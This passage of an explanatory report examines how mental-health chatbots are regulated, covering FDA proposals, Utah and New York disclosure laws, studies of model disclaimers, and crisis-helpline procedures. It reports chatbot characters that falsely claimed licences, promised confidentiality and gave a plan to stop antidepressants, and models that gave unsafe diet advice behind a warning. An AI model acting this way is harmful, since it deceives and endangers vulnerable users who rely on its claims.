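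The committee thought such a product could widen access, especially in rural areas, but it asked for strong evidence. It wanted trials with better comparisons than a waiting list, measures of patients' daily functioning as well as symptom scores, and data on how often the product would miss a sign of danger. After launch, according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the maker should watch for drift from the product's intended use.

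The FDA then made the example riskier in stages. Committee members were more worried about selling the product without a prescription, and even more worried about letting it diagnose depression by itself. They thought the most dangerous version was one that diagnosed and treated several conditions in people who just felt sad, and they would require very strong evidence for it. But people who feel sad can already talk to a general-purpose chatbot without a diagnosis or a prescription. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, had said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available tools.

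In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. It proposes judging risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting on its own, and by how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. Telling the woman to go back to her partner could rank quite high on those scales, because the advice is directive and a mistake about the doorway could get her hurt. But the paper leaves open which software counts as a device, so the scales may not apply to her conversation at all.

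MedTech Dive describes another idea in the paper, a "competency-based assessment" modelled on how doctors qualify and practise, with exams, supervision and public reporting. This seems sensible for a system with too many possible replies to check. It also shows how much the regulator has had to change its approach since scripted chatbots, whose scripts an examiner could read in full.

None of this is binding. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported hundreds of responses. Formal rules may be years away, since the main guidance on AI devices came several years after the FDA's first discussion paper in 2019.

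As of September 2026, the FDA said it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI but none with generative AI. UpDoc looks like an exception, since its patients talk to a language model. The agency may exclude it because a fixed algorithm sets the dose. Either way, the FDA has authorised no generative AI device for mental health.

The FDA has allowed Limbic's AI therapy service into a pilot scheme called TEMPO, which lets companies offer certain devices before authorisation if they collect data on how patients fare. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot* describes 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, given by an AI voice agent over the telephone and overseen by a clinician. The service is open to people on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, except those with certain conditions. If the data are good, this could be a much cheaper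 way to gather evidence than the one Darcy described.

### Britain and Germany

British and German regulators also start from the maker's intended purpose, so a general-purpose chatbot with no medical claims can fall outside their device rules. Germany differs in that, since 2020, doctors have been able to prescribe approved health apps, and public health insurers pay for them. The maker must show that the app improves patients' health or care. If early results are promising, it can get a provisional listing, normally for a year, and earn money while it finishes the study. Several programmes for depression have used this route. In Germany, Woebot's maker would still have had to pay for trials, but it would have known that insurers might pay for the product afterwards.

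### Whether the rules burden the wrong products

Critics say that regulating chatbots by their claimed purpose burdens the wrong companies. A company that tests its chatbot and wants to say it treats depression faces years of expense, while a company that makes no claims can answer the same questions from the same people without review. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) argued that language models regularly function as mental-health tools whatever their makers call them, and that many developers choose labels such as "wellness" or "companionship" to avoid being treated as device makers. Illinois's ban on AI therapy has a similar weakness.

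Woebot's history and Darcy's decision to avoid the FDA with her next product both support the criticism. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". At the November meeting, Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research centre, argued that wellness and treatment overlap because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The FDA distinguishes the two by what the company intended when it launched the product, even if a user later reaches a crisis.

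The criticism also depends on the tested products being safer or more useful than the general-purpose chatbots that replace them. That is plausible for a scripted chatbot in a crisis, since it can't generate a dangerous reply that isn't in its script. But Woebot's first trial compared it with an e-book, not with ChatGPT. Some former Woebot users may now get better help from a general-purpose chatbot that can follow what they are saying, and others may get worse help. Without a direct comparison, nobody can tell whether losing Woebot did harm overall.

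The FDA has only partly answered its critics. It says it oversees products with a medical purpose and matches its scrutiny to their risk, and Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* (2025) quotes its statement that this approach covers generative products too. The agency has also suggested that it might accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This and the pilot scheme could reduce the burden on future products like Woebot, but they do nothing about ChatGPT. When MedTech Dive asked whether the FDA was working on a specific policy for generative AI in mental health, the agency's parent department didn't give an explicit answer, although the FDA's list of work for the year includes guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental-health devices.

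There is a reasonable case for the FDA's restraint. A rule based on how people use a product could cover almost anything, even a diary in which someone writes about panic attacks. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that even the current approach could sweep in useful wellness apps. If OpenAI needed authorisation before ChatGPT could respond to distress, it might well block those conversations instead of running trials, and people would turn to smaller services that ignored the rule. Authorisation also suits products that stay the same. Zuckerman, who wants stricter regulation, told the meeting that it is nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly, especially for an understaffed agency.

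Two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked the FDA to make developers of mental-health tools provide an interface through which independent researchers, clinicians and patients could test the models, including with simulated crises. Their proposal depends less on labels, and would let testers try the same simulated patient on Woebot's successors, on Ash and on ChatGPT, and repeat the test after every update. An outside tester with that access might have caught Tessa's upgrade months before Maxwell did. The FDA could probably require such an interface only for products it already regulates as devices, so extending the requirement to general-purpose chatbots would probably take an act of Congress.

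## Disclosure laws and what disclaimers do

Posting a notice costs a company far less than running a clinical trial, and several US states have made notices their first rule for chatbots. An identity notice states that the user is talking to software. A competence notice states that the software may be wrong or isn't qualified to advise. Utah and New York require only identity notices, which makes sense if the problem is impersonation. An identity notice gives no new information to the woman with the quarrel, who already knows she is talking to a chatbot.

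### Utah's law on mental-health chatbots

Utah's law took effect on 7 May 2025, three months before Illinois banned AI therapy. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), a mental-health chatbot must disclose that it is AI and not a human before someone first uses it, at the start of a conversation after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. Someone who talks to the chatbot every evening is more likely to be relying on it than someone who returns after a week away, but might see the notice only once.

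The law applies to generative chatbots that hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist, if the company presents the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental-health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. Because of the "reasonable person" test, a company can't avoid the law just by calling its chatbot a self-care tool. Chatbots that only give scripted replies are exempt, so Tessa would have been exempt until Cass added generative answers.

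Companies can be fined up to $2,500 per violation. They also may not sell users' conversations or use what someone types to choose which advertisements to show them.

Utah offers companies a defence that Illinois doesn't. If the state accuses a company of breaking professional licensing rules, the company can defend itself by showing that it wrote a safety policy, filed it with the state's consumer protection division and followed it. The policy must describe how licensed therapists help develop the chatbot, how the company responds in real time when someone is in danger, and how it puts users' safety ahead of engagement. It must also describe tests to ensure that the chatbot's replies are no riskier than therapy with a licensed human. This standard is demanding because a company would need to know how often human therapy does harm. But the law requires the division only to accept the filing,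 not to approve the policy. The defence also doesn't excuse a company for failing to give a required notice.

A second Utah law covers other chatbots. Route Fifty's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more* (2025) reported that the law narrowed a rule from the previous year that its sponsor had come to consider too broad. Companies now must disclose up front only in "high risk" interactions, which include financial, legal, medical and mental-health advice. Relationship advice isn't on that list, so the woman with the quarrel might see no notice. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the law also gives a safe harbour to companies whose AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout the interaction. That gives cautious companies a reason to label everything. A Utah bill on companion chatbots passed the House by 68 votes to 1 in 2026 but failed in the Senate, according to the legal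 tracker Ungovr.

### New York's repeated reminders

New York's law on companion chatbots has applied since November 2025. *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though one opening notice a day is enough, and repeat it at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The law defines a companion by almost the same three features, including unprompted questions about emotions, as Assembly Bill 1064, California's vetoed bill on minors.

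In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Assembly member Alex Bores justified the reminders by arguing that people who know they are talking to AI still start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. If he is right, a notice can be useful even when it contains nothing new. But three hours is a long gap between notices. Someone who chats for two hours every night would see one notice a day and never be interrupted, while someone in a seven-hour session would see three.

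New York went further for children in October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bars companion chatbots from claiming to be real people or to have human emotions when they talk to minors. Gioino (2026) reported in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* that the law also bans flattery built to keep children engaged and covers any user whose age the company hasn't confirmed. Reports differ on when it starts. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, gave 1 January, but a later report, *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), gave June 2027 for the state's new child chatbot protections.

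### Why notices are easy to enforce

An investigator can check most of these rules just by using an account and keeping track of time. In Utah, the investigator could open the app, ask whether it is AI, stay away for eight days and come back. In New York, the investigator could keep a conversation going for a little over three hours. Screenshots would prove a breach. The investigator doesn't have to read users' private conversations or judge the quality of the advice, on which the clinicians and counsellors in the British trial barely agreed.

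Compliance is also easy, because ordinary software can display a notice on a timer, whatever the language model generates. Utah's rule about users who ask whether they are talking to an AI is harder to follow, because the model has to recognise the question and answer it truthfully. Users may ask indirectly, for example by asking a chatbot where it grew up.

| | Utah, mental-health chatbots | New York, companion chatbots |
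|---|---|---|
| When the notice must appear | Before first use, after seven days away, and when the user asks | At the start, up to once a day, and every three hours |
| What a daily one-hour user sees | One notice, unless they ask | One notice a day |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation | $15,000 per day |
| Enforcer | Consumer protection division | Attorney general |

Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* describes the New York penalty and notes that users can't sue under the law. New York counts the penalty by the day, which avoids arguments over what counts as one violation, a question Illinois's law leaves open. A company that ignored the New York rule for a year could owe about $5.5 million.

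A company could still dispute some details, such as whether a notice in pale grey type is conspicuous or whether a 20-minute break restarts the three-hour clock. These are small problems compared with deciding whether a conversation "improved" someone's mental health. New York's newer law is much harder to apply. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told Levy that several of its categories are broad or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. An investigator can easily check whether a reminder appeared, but may struggle to determine whether "that was brave of you" is flattery.

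### How often models disclaim

A model may include a disclaimer even where no law requires it. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens with mental-health questions. They wrote 19 short cases, mostly about conditions such as panic disorder and bulimia, and made three versions of each, in which a clinician described a patient, a relative described a loved one, or people described themselves. They paired each version with five questions and sent each pair three times to 41 models, which produced 35,055 replies. Another language model then checked each reply for a statement that the chatbot wasn't a doctor or wasn't qualified, and for advice to consult a professional.

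Only 11% of the replies contained the disclaimer, while 85% recommended seeing a professional. The second figure may be somewhat high, because in a sample that humans also read, they found such a recommendation in 74% of replies, while the model labeled 85% as having one. The human readers often disagreed with each other too, partly because it is hard to say whether "your doctor may suggest this" counts as advice to see a doctor.

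Models varied widely around the 11% average. Twenty-one of the 41 included the disclaimer in fewer than 2% of replies, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. These figures are for models without added instructions. A consumer app may show its own notice around the model's answer.

When the asker wrote as a clinician, recommendations to see a professional fell from 95% to 66%, and disclaimers from 14% to 6%. That is mostly sensible, since a psychiatrist asking about a patient doesn't need to be told to consult a psychiatrist. But the models had no way to check who was asking, so a patient who writes in clinical shorthand may get an answer meant for a clinician.

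The models also gave clinicians more information. Only one drug has US approval for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question about what to do, the models recommended it in 92% of replies to clinicians and 18% of replies to patients. Some patients might be better off not getting a drug name from a chatbot, but others would miss a useful chance to ask their doctor about it.

Sonali Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that the share of model answers to medical questions with a disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. The 11% in the newer audit doesn't show a recovery, because the questions were different and a few models account for much of it. Some of the audit's figures fit the earlier decline. OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 Turbo included the disclaimer in 12% of its replies to patients, and its GPT-5.6 models in 1% or fewer. But Flathers and colleagues found no clear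 pattern across generations when they included all developers. Whether the decline did any harm depends on whether users were paying attention to the disclaimers.

### Whether disclaimers change what people do

There is little direct evidence on what disclaimers do. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate about ten short paragraphs each, on finance, medicine or AI. Each paragraph had either no disclaimer or one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Trust averaged 3.94 on a five-point scale. Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and the averages ranged from 3.12 with no disclaimer to 3.40 with a bold one. Placement made no statistically significant difference.

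This is weak evidence that disclaimers fail. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence above the middle of the scale, so the question probably measured something else. The sample was also small and highly educated, and nobody had to act on the advice. A disclaimer might even increase confidence in the AI, as it did for one participant, who said the notice made the AI seem aware of its limitations.

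Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on identity labels. About 1,600 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. The researchers told some of them that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Most people believed the label they saw, but it made no significant difference to how much the argument changed their minds. This suggests that knowing the source of a persuasive text does little to weaken its effect, although the study tested policy arguments rather than personal advice.

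The British trial warned every participant. A better test of disclaimers would show the warning to a random half. If 75% of people follow the advice without a warning, researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group, or 2,500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. The British trial had 2,302 participants, so a trial of this size is feasible. A large AI company could recruit that many users in minutes, but it would still have to ask them weeks later whether they had followed the advice.

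Frequent notices may also stop attracting attention. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used trained classifiers to sort more than 1.8 million real messages to chatbots. Over a third of the requests for information concerned sensitive areas such as health, money, law or moral questions. Requiring a warning on each of these would produce so many warnings that users would probably learn to skip them, including the few that mattered.

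A disclaimer doesn't have to work very well to be worthwhile. It drives almost nobody to another service, so it avoids the main drawback of a ban. At the earlier invented rate of 2 users harmed per thousand, a notice that led one in twenty of those users to disregard the bad advice would lower the rate to 1.9. That gain is small, but the notice costs almost nothing. It would be a mistake only if it hurt some people itself, or if legislators accepted it in place of something that worked better.

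### Whether reminders hurt lonely users

Most lonely people who use a companion chatbot already know it is software, but they may get comfort from it partly by not thinking about that. A reminder that it is software, shown during a bad night, gives them no new information and may draw their attention to having no human to talk to. Someone who has just mentioned suicidal thoughts might take the reminder as a rejection and stop talking.

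Some research indirectly supports this worry. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found in 2024 that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) cites work in which people who saw chatbots as more humanlike often reported less loneliness. This is only a correlation, and reminding people that a chatbot is AI might not change how humanlike it seems to them after months of use.

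*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports more mixed results from a three-week trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Within the companion group, people who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. The trial didn't test reminders, so it can't show that a reminder would have removed those effects.

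There are also reasons to think reminders help. *The Rise of AI Companions: Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing, especially if they used them intensively. It recommends making clear that a chatbot isn't a person, has no feelings and can't replace human care. Some Replika users have come to believe that the chatbot has emotional needs they must meet, which has harmed their mental health. They could be relieved to be reminded that it has no such needs.

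The effect probably varies between users, and timing may matter as much as wording. A notice at the start of a session seems much less likely to hurt than one that arrives just after a confession. New York's law allows at most three hours between reminders, so an operator could show one early, at a natural pause, but couldn't delay it past three hours even if the user was in distress.

### When unsafe advice follows a warning

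A disclaimer can make a dangerous answer look responsible. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, found this in replies to questions about food and eating disorders. They sent 11,712 prompts to three small models from 2024 that anyone can download. Each prompt joined a context, such as "I have anorexia", to a request, such as one for a very low-calorie meal plan.

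The researchers use "disclaimer-compliance" to describe replies in which the model opens with a warning or a suggestion to see a specialist, then gives the dietary advice anyway. Tessa did something similar when it recommended both professional help and a daily calorie limit to Sharon Maxwell. The warning may make the reader trust the advice more without changing it, and an inspector who checked only for a warning would pass the reply.

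The pattern was rare, appearing in at most 7% of one model's replies to ordinary questions and in under 0.5% of any model's replies when the user disclosed an eating disorder or gave a misleading context. Models more often gave the advice with no warning. The Qwen model did so 54% of the time when an ordinary request came with a risky context. The results may not apply to current commercial models, which are far larger and have had more safety training.

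An eating-disorder clinician on the research team reviewed 268 of the replies and judged only 45% safe. Every outright refusal counted as safe. That may be too generous, since in one prompt someone with anorexia asks whether they can eat butter. A refusal avoids diet talk but could leave that person more frightened of butter. The clinicians whom Pucci and colleagues consulted cautioned that refusing isn't enough and that replies need to balance empathy with safety.

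### When a character contradicts the notice

On a companion app, the company writes the disclaimer, but a language model generates the character's messages, which can contradict it. Hengesbach and Winters (2026) tested this on Character.AI in *No license required*, a report from the Consumer Federation of America and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund. A researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with their antidepressant and their psychiatrist. The researcher had one conversation of about 100 to 200 messages with each of five popular characters, four therapists and a psychiatrist. Each character had more than a million prior user interactions.

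Character.AI showed users two clear notices. The first appeared when a conversation began and warned that the character was "not a real person or licensed professional". It disappeared once the user started typing, but a line below the text box remained, stating that the character was AI and that users should treat everything it said as fiction.

The characters and their profiles repeatedly contradicted this. One character was described in its profile as a licensed therapist, and another as trained to diagnose and treat mental illness. In conversation, one character claimed to hold a licence, and another said it had been through a similar experience with medication. All five promised confidentiality, although the company's terms let it use and commercialise what people type.

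The disclaimer stayed below the text box throughout the conversations. Two of the characters first told the user to consult a doctor before changing any medication, but later gave a plan for coming off the antidepressant. One of these urged the user to "forget the professional advice for a moment".

The test can't show how often this happens, because it involved one tester, five characters and a user who kept returning to the idea of stopping the medication. It does show that a company can display a prominent, accurate notice while its product gives users the opposite message. Real users might well give more weight to a character that has spent an hour responding to their problems than to an unchanging line of small print.

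Utah's rule that a chatbot must identify itself when asked would help a little, because the chatbot has to make the correction within the conversation. But a character could admit to being AI and still claim a licence or promise secrecy. State bans on posing as a licensed professional cover false claims of a licence. Hengesbach and Winters urge regulators to act against false promises of privacy under existing laws on deceptive business practices, which apply regardless of the notice below the text box.

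## How crisis helplines limit advice and handle danger

Most people who ring a crisis helpline know that they aren't speaking to a doctor, so helplines rely less on notices saying so than on rules about what a listener may say and when a listener must act. Like chatbots, listeners hear from strangers about quarrels, debts and thoughts of suicide, often late at night, and hear only one side. Chatbots often respond to signs of danger by giving a helpline's number, so these rules also affect any user who rings it.

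### Listening without giving advice

Samaritans, a charity with more than 200 branches and locations across the UK and Ireland, limits what its volunteers do rather than what callers may discuss. According to its *Contact a Samaritan*, people commonly call about relationships, money, loneliness or thoughts of suicide. The charity tells them "We won't make decisions for you" and "Our advice or opinions are not important." It also warns that its phone line may not suit people looking for advice.

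If the woman with the quarrel rang a helpline, a volunteer might ask how she felt when her partner stood in the doorway, but wouldn't tell her whether to leave him. If she wanted advice, the volunteer might give her contact details for a specialist organisation. The rule against giving advice protects her from a judgement based on only some of the facts, and it suits volunteers who aren't mental-health professionals. It could also leave her without a plan for when he comes back.

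This limits scope, but less than a ban on relationship advice would. She can still talk about the quarrel for as long as she needs to, so she has less reason to go elsewhere.

### The 988 procedure

The US 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a network of more than 200 local crisis centres that people can call, text or message online. It had received 23.3 million contacts since its launch in July 2022, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). Its counsellors follow a more directive procedure than Samaritans volunteers do. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires them to ask about suicide in every conversation.

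The accompanying guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, gives two questions. One asks whether the person has thought about suicide that day or in the few days before, and the other whether they have already done something that day to hurt themselves. Counsellors can use their own words, but should ask within roughly five minutes, or five to seven messages by text.

If someone has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor assesses their desire to die, their intent, their capability and their "buffers", the things that might keep them from suicide. They then agree on a safety plan, ideally a written document that covers warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and how to make the person's surroundings safer. The counsellor ends by offering a follow-up if the person needs one.

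The procedure changes if the counsellor judges that someone is at imminent risk, meaning that without action they are "likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future". The counsellor must first try to get the person to help keep themselves safe, using the least invasive step that will work. The counsellor may send emergency services without consent "only as a last resort", when the person can't or won't cooperate or has already begun an attempt. A supervisor must be available at all hours and review every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours.

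Samaritans also asks about suicide on every call, according to the Nightline Association, which supports student helplines. The two services differ more in how they respond to the answer.

| The caller | Samaritans | 988 Lifeline |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to know whether to leave her partner | Listens and gives no opinion | Asks about suicide, then helps her work through the problem |
| Has thought about suicide this week but has no plan | Listens and talks it through | Assesses her safety and agrees a plan with her |
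| Intends to end her life tonight, sounds lucid and refuses help | Probably respects her decision, unless a safeguarding exception applies | Sends emergency services if nothing less invasive works |
| Has taken an overdose and is confused | Calls an ambulance | Calls emergency services |

The third row is the most contentious. Samaritans says it may call an ambulance if a caller seems incapable of making rational decisions. But 988's policy is to override a refusal of help whenever the person is at imminent risk, however rational they sound.

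### What researchers heard on the calls

Counsellors may not follow a written procedure. In 2003 and 2004 Brian Mishara and colleagues had researchers listen unobtrusively to calls on an earlier US network. *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007) describes 2,611 monitored calls to 14 centres, whose quality varied greatly.

*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) summarises results for 1,431 crisis line calls. Counsellors didn't ask about suicidal thoughts in half of them, and fell below minimum standards in 15.6%, for example by showing no empathy or respect. In four cases the counsellor told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. The researchers studying the calls twice had to start an emergency rescue themselves because the counsellor hadn't.

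The monitors also heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services in six cases and took no rescue action in ten, according to *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a paper from the non-profit that runs 988. These failures led the network to write its first guidelines on imminent risk.

Later monitoring suggests some improvement. In 2014, researchers listened to 241 calls to ten accredited hotlines in California. Counsellors at centres in the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. Better centres may have been more likely to join the network, so its standards may not explain the whole gap.

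### A trial of retraining

In a trial published in 2013, Madelyn Gould and colleagues tested whether training counsellors changes what happens on a call. It is the closest human parallel to behavioural training in chatbots, because the researchers tried to change how counsellors answered while the phone number, the centres and the kind of caller stayed the same.

The researchers randomly assigned 17 centres to receive a course called Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST) in one of three periods. Two staff members from each centre spent five days learning to teach it, then ran two-day workshops for their colleagues. Staggering the dates let the researchers compare trained counsellors with those at centres still waiting for the course during the same months. This mattered because the trial ran from June 2008 to December 2009, during a recession. If callers became more desperate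 as people lost their jobs, a simple before-and-after comparison could have made the training look useless.

Monitors rated 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal people without knowing which centre they were hearing or whether the counsellor had taken the ASIST course. By the end of the call, people who spoke to ASIST-trained counsellors seemed less suicidal, less depressed, less overwhelmed and more hopeful than those who spoke to untrained ones. The largest effect was on suicidal feeling, with the odds of a better rating 1.74 times as high. For example, if 30% of callers seemed clearly less suicidal after talking to an untrained counsellor, about 43% would after talking to a trained one. For depression the odds ratio was 1.31, which would raise 30% to 36%.

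The counsellors' behaviour changed in only a few ways. Those with the training more often explored a caller's reasons for living and mixed feelings about dying, and their calls were longer. But they weren't more likely to ask about plans, intent or earlier attempts, and the monitors didn't rate their behaviour as more positive overall. LivingWorks, which sells the course, quotes the trial's explanation that the centres' routine training already covered much of the same material. The results suggest that teaching some specific habits helped, although the trial can't show which ones made the difference.

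Researchers who watched recordings of the workshops judged that most trainers covered at least two thirds of the material, but rated only 18% of the observed teaching as solidly capable. Better teaching might have had a larger effect.

Hoffberg and colleagues call this trial the most robust evidence on what happens during calls, and rate its risk of bias as moderate. Its main weakness is that monitoring ended when the caller hung up, so monitors could hear someone become calmer but couldn't tell whether they were safe the next morning.

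### What happens after the call

In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers an average of 13 days after their call. Almost 98% said the call had helped, and 88% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves. Even so, 41% had thought about killing themselves since the call.

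Callers who felt that their counsellor had listened and worked with them were more likely to say the call had helped, and less likely to have had suicidal thoughts again. A mental-health referral made no significant difference to any of the outcomes. Having a safety plan was linked to finding the call more helpful, but not to fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards.

These results probably overstate how well the service works. Counsellors chose whom to invite, many of those invited were never interviewed, and the study left out anyone who needed emergency services. People who were already recovering may also have remembered their counsellor more kindly. Results for text are less impressive, which matters when comparing helplines with chatbots. In an earlier survey of the network's online chat service, two thirds of suicidal users found the conversation helpful, and nearly half felt less suicidal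 by the end. Some of the difference may be because the chat survey was automated rather than conducted by an interviewer.

Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed 33 studies, of which only two were randomised trials and about 80% had a high risk of bias. Researchers cannot ethically leave a random selection of suicidal callers unanswered, and the closure of NEDA's helpline left no data on its callers either.

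Older people in Hong Kong who used one helpline died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of older people in general. That mostly shows that people in danger call helplines, so comparing callers with the general public is a poor way to judge whether a helpline works. The same caution applies to comparing people who confide in chatbots with people who don't.

### Sending help without consent

Counsellors on the 988 crisis line rarely send emergency services against a caller's wishes, but this is the most disputed part of their work. Drapeau analysed nearly 2 million calls from October 2019 to September 2023, at centres that reported what they did about imminent risk. Counsellors sent emergency services in 2.0% of calls, and did so without the caller's agreement in 0.8%, or up to 1.1% counting cases where responders couldn't find the person. They sent help without agreement for about a quarter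 of the callers they judged to be at imminent risk.

The group of centres behind these figures changed over the period and shrank from about 90 to 20. In 2007, one centre sent emergency services in 0.5% of calls and another in 8.5%, so a caller's chance of a police visit may depend partly on which centre answers.

988 Lifeline (2024) argues that its primary mission is to prevent suicide, so it must act when someone is in imminent danger and no less invasive plan is possible. The 33 attempts that Mishara's team overheard are good evidence for this. The caller changed their mind in eight of them, which suggests that a refusal of help during a crisis may not last. Drapeau told CBS News, in *Will 988 call the police?*, that he doubted the service could abolish all involuntary interventions, because someone injured by an attempt during a call needs a response.

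The most detailed case against the practice is *The Problem With 988* (Leigh, Latty and colleagues, 2024), partly funded by Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line for transgender people. It draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had been through mental-health crises. Some described police violence, forced hospital treatment or losing a job after a helpline sent responders. Others avoided helplines, or hid how they felt when they called. One person with long-standing suicidal thoughts said they called to stop those thoughts from becoming dangerous, but that the word "suicide" put inexperienced counsellors on alert.

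Leigh and colleagues want helplines to send responders only with consent. They also want 988 to drop its risk assessments, citing a review of 50 years of research that found such predictions little better than chance. This finding is a strong objection to sending police because of a risk score, but a much weaker one when someone has already taken an overdose, since the counsellor isn't predicting anything.

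They also dispute the 2% figure, citing a 2022 survey of state crisis lines in which an average of 3.6% of calls led to a police dispatch. That average is misleading because a few states with very high rates, up to 17.3%, pull it up, and the median was 2.0%. The survey also included lines outside the 988 network. But their complaint about secrecy is fair. They first requested federal data on interventions in July 2022 and waited two years for a partial reply with none of that data in it.

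Many people worry that calling 988 will bring the police. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 adults that Drapeau cites, 41% had this concern, although CBS News reported about one in five for the same survey. Neither figure measures how many people in danger decided not to call.

The argument could depend on that unknown number. Suppose, with invented figures, that one involuntary dispatch in 50 prevents a death, while one ordinary call in 2,000 does. At a dispatch rate of 0.8%, 10,000 calls would lead to 80 involuntary dispatches, which would prevent 1.6 deaths. The policy would lead to more deaths than it prevented if it deterred more than 3,200 other people from calling. But people who don't call because they fear the police may be in much more danger than the average caller. If a call were ten times as likely to save them, the break-even number would fall to 320. Any harm from the dispatches themselves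 would lower it further.

Better counselling could reduce the need for this trade-off. In a 2012 study of 491 imminent-risk calls, the odds of sending help without the caller's cooperation were about twice as high for volunteers as for paid staff. Counsellors who worked longer weekly shifts also did this less often. These findings fit the view that skilled counsellors can more often persuade callers to accept help, though they don't prove that experience made the difference.

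In a 2023 survey of counsellors, CrisisCrowd found that some centres teach them how to tell a caller that help is coming without the caller's consent, while others tell them never to mention it. Even someone who supports involuntary rescue could object to this secrecy, because callers who learn that a counsellor misled them may not ring again. The December 2022 revision of the policy dropped the term "active rescue", but a former crisis line director told Mad in America that the policy was not very different in practice.

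### What a chatbot could copy

A company could give a chatbot a defined role like that of a Samaritans volunteer, training it to ask questions and help users in distress think instead of giving them verdicts. The woman with the quarrel would get a conversation about the doorway rather than a ruling on her relationship. This wouldn't suit everyone, since many people open a chatbot because they want an answer, but it would be much less abrupt than a refusal.

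Samaritans also limits very frequent use. If someone makes 100 calls or spends 20 hours on the phone within 30 days, the charity can restrict their number while staff talk to them about other support and a plan for future calls. Twenty hours in 30 days averages 40 minutes a day, which a keen user of a companion app could easily exceed. Samaritans sets this limit partly to keep lines free for others, a reason that hardly applies to software. A company that profits from long conversations also has less incentive to impose one.

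Supervision could be more thorough for chatbots than for helplines, because every conversation already exists as text. A company could have clinicians review a sample and use software to look for signs of danger that the chatbot missed, although users may not want strangers reading what they wrote. Helplines are moving towards automated review too. *The use of voice based AI in 988 crisis counseling* describes a randomised trial in which 50 call-takers get automated feedback on how they assess suicide risk.

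Companies could also copy the staggered trial. They could release a retrained model to randomly chosen groups of users on different dates, and have raters compare the conversations without knowing which version produced them. This would be cheaper than training 17 call centres. Unlike Gould's team, a company could ask the same users how they were a month later.

A chatbot can easily follow the lower steps of 988's escalation ladder by asking directly about suicide, helping someone write a safety plan and encouraging them to contact a friend. The top step is much riskier for a system with a huge number of users, few of whom are in immediate danger. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves imminent danger, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly. If the company sent police to all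 of them, about 11 visits in 12 would be mistakes. A human reviewer could remove many of the errors, but would then be doing much of a crisis counsellor's job.

A chatbot also can't replace a person who stays on the line. In three of the six dispatches in Mishara's study, the counsellor kept talking until help arrived. Software can keep replying for as long, but it can't hear someone's speech become slurred if they are typing, and the user knows nobody is waiting with them. 988's policy also requires centres to check that responders reached the person, but a chatbot company usually has no relationship with the local emergency services and may not know where the user is.

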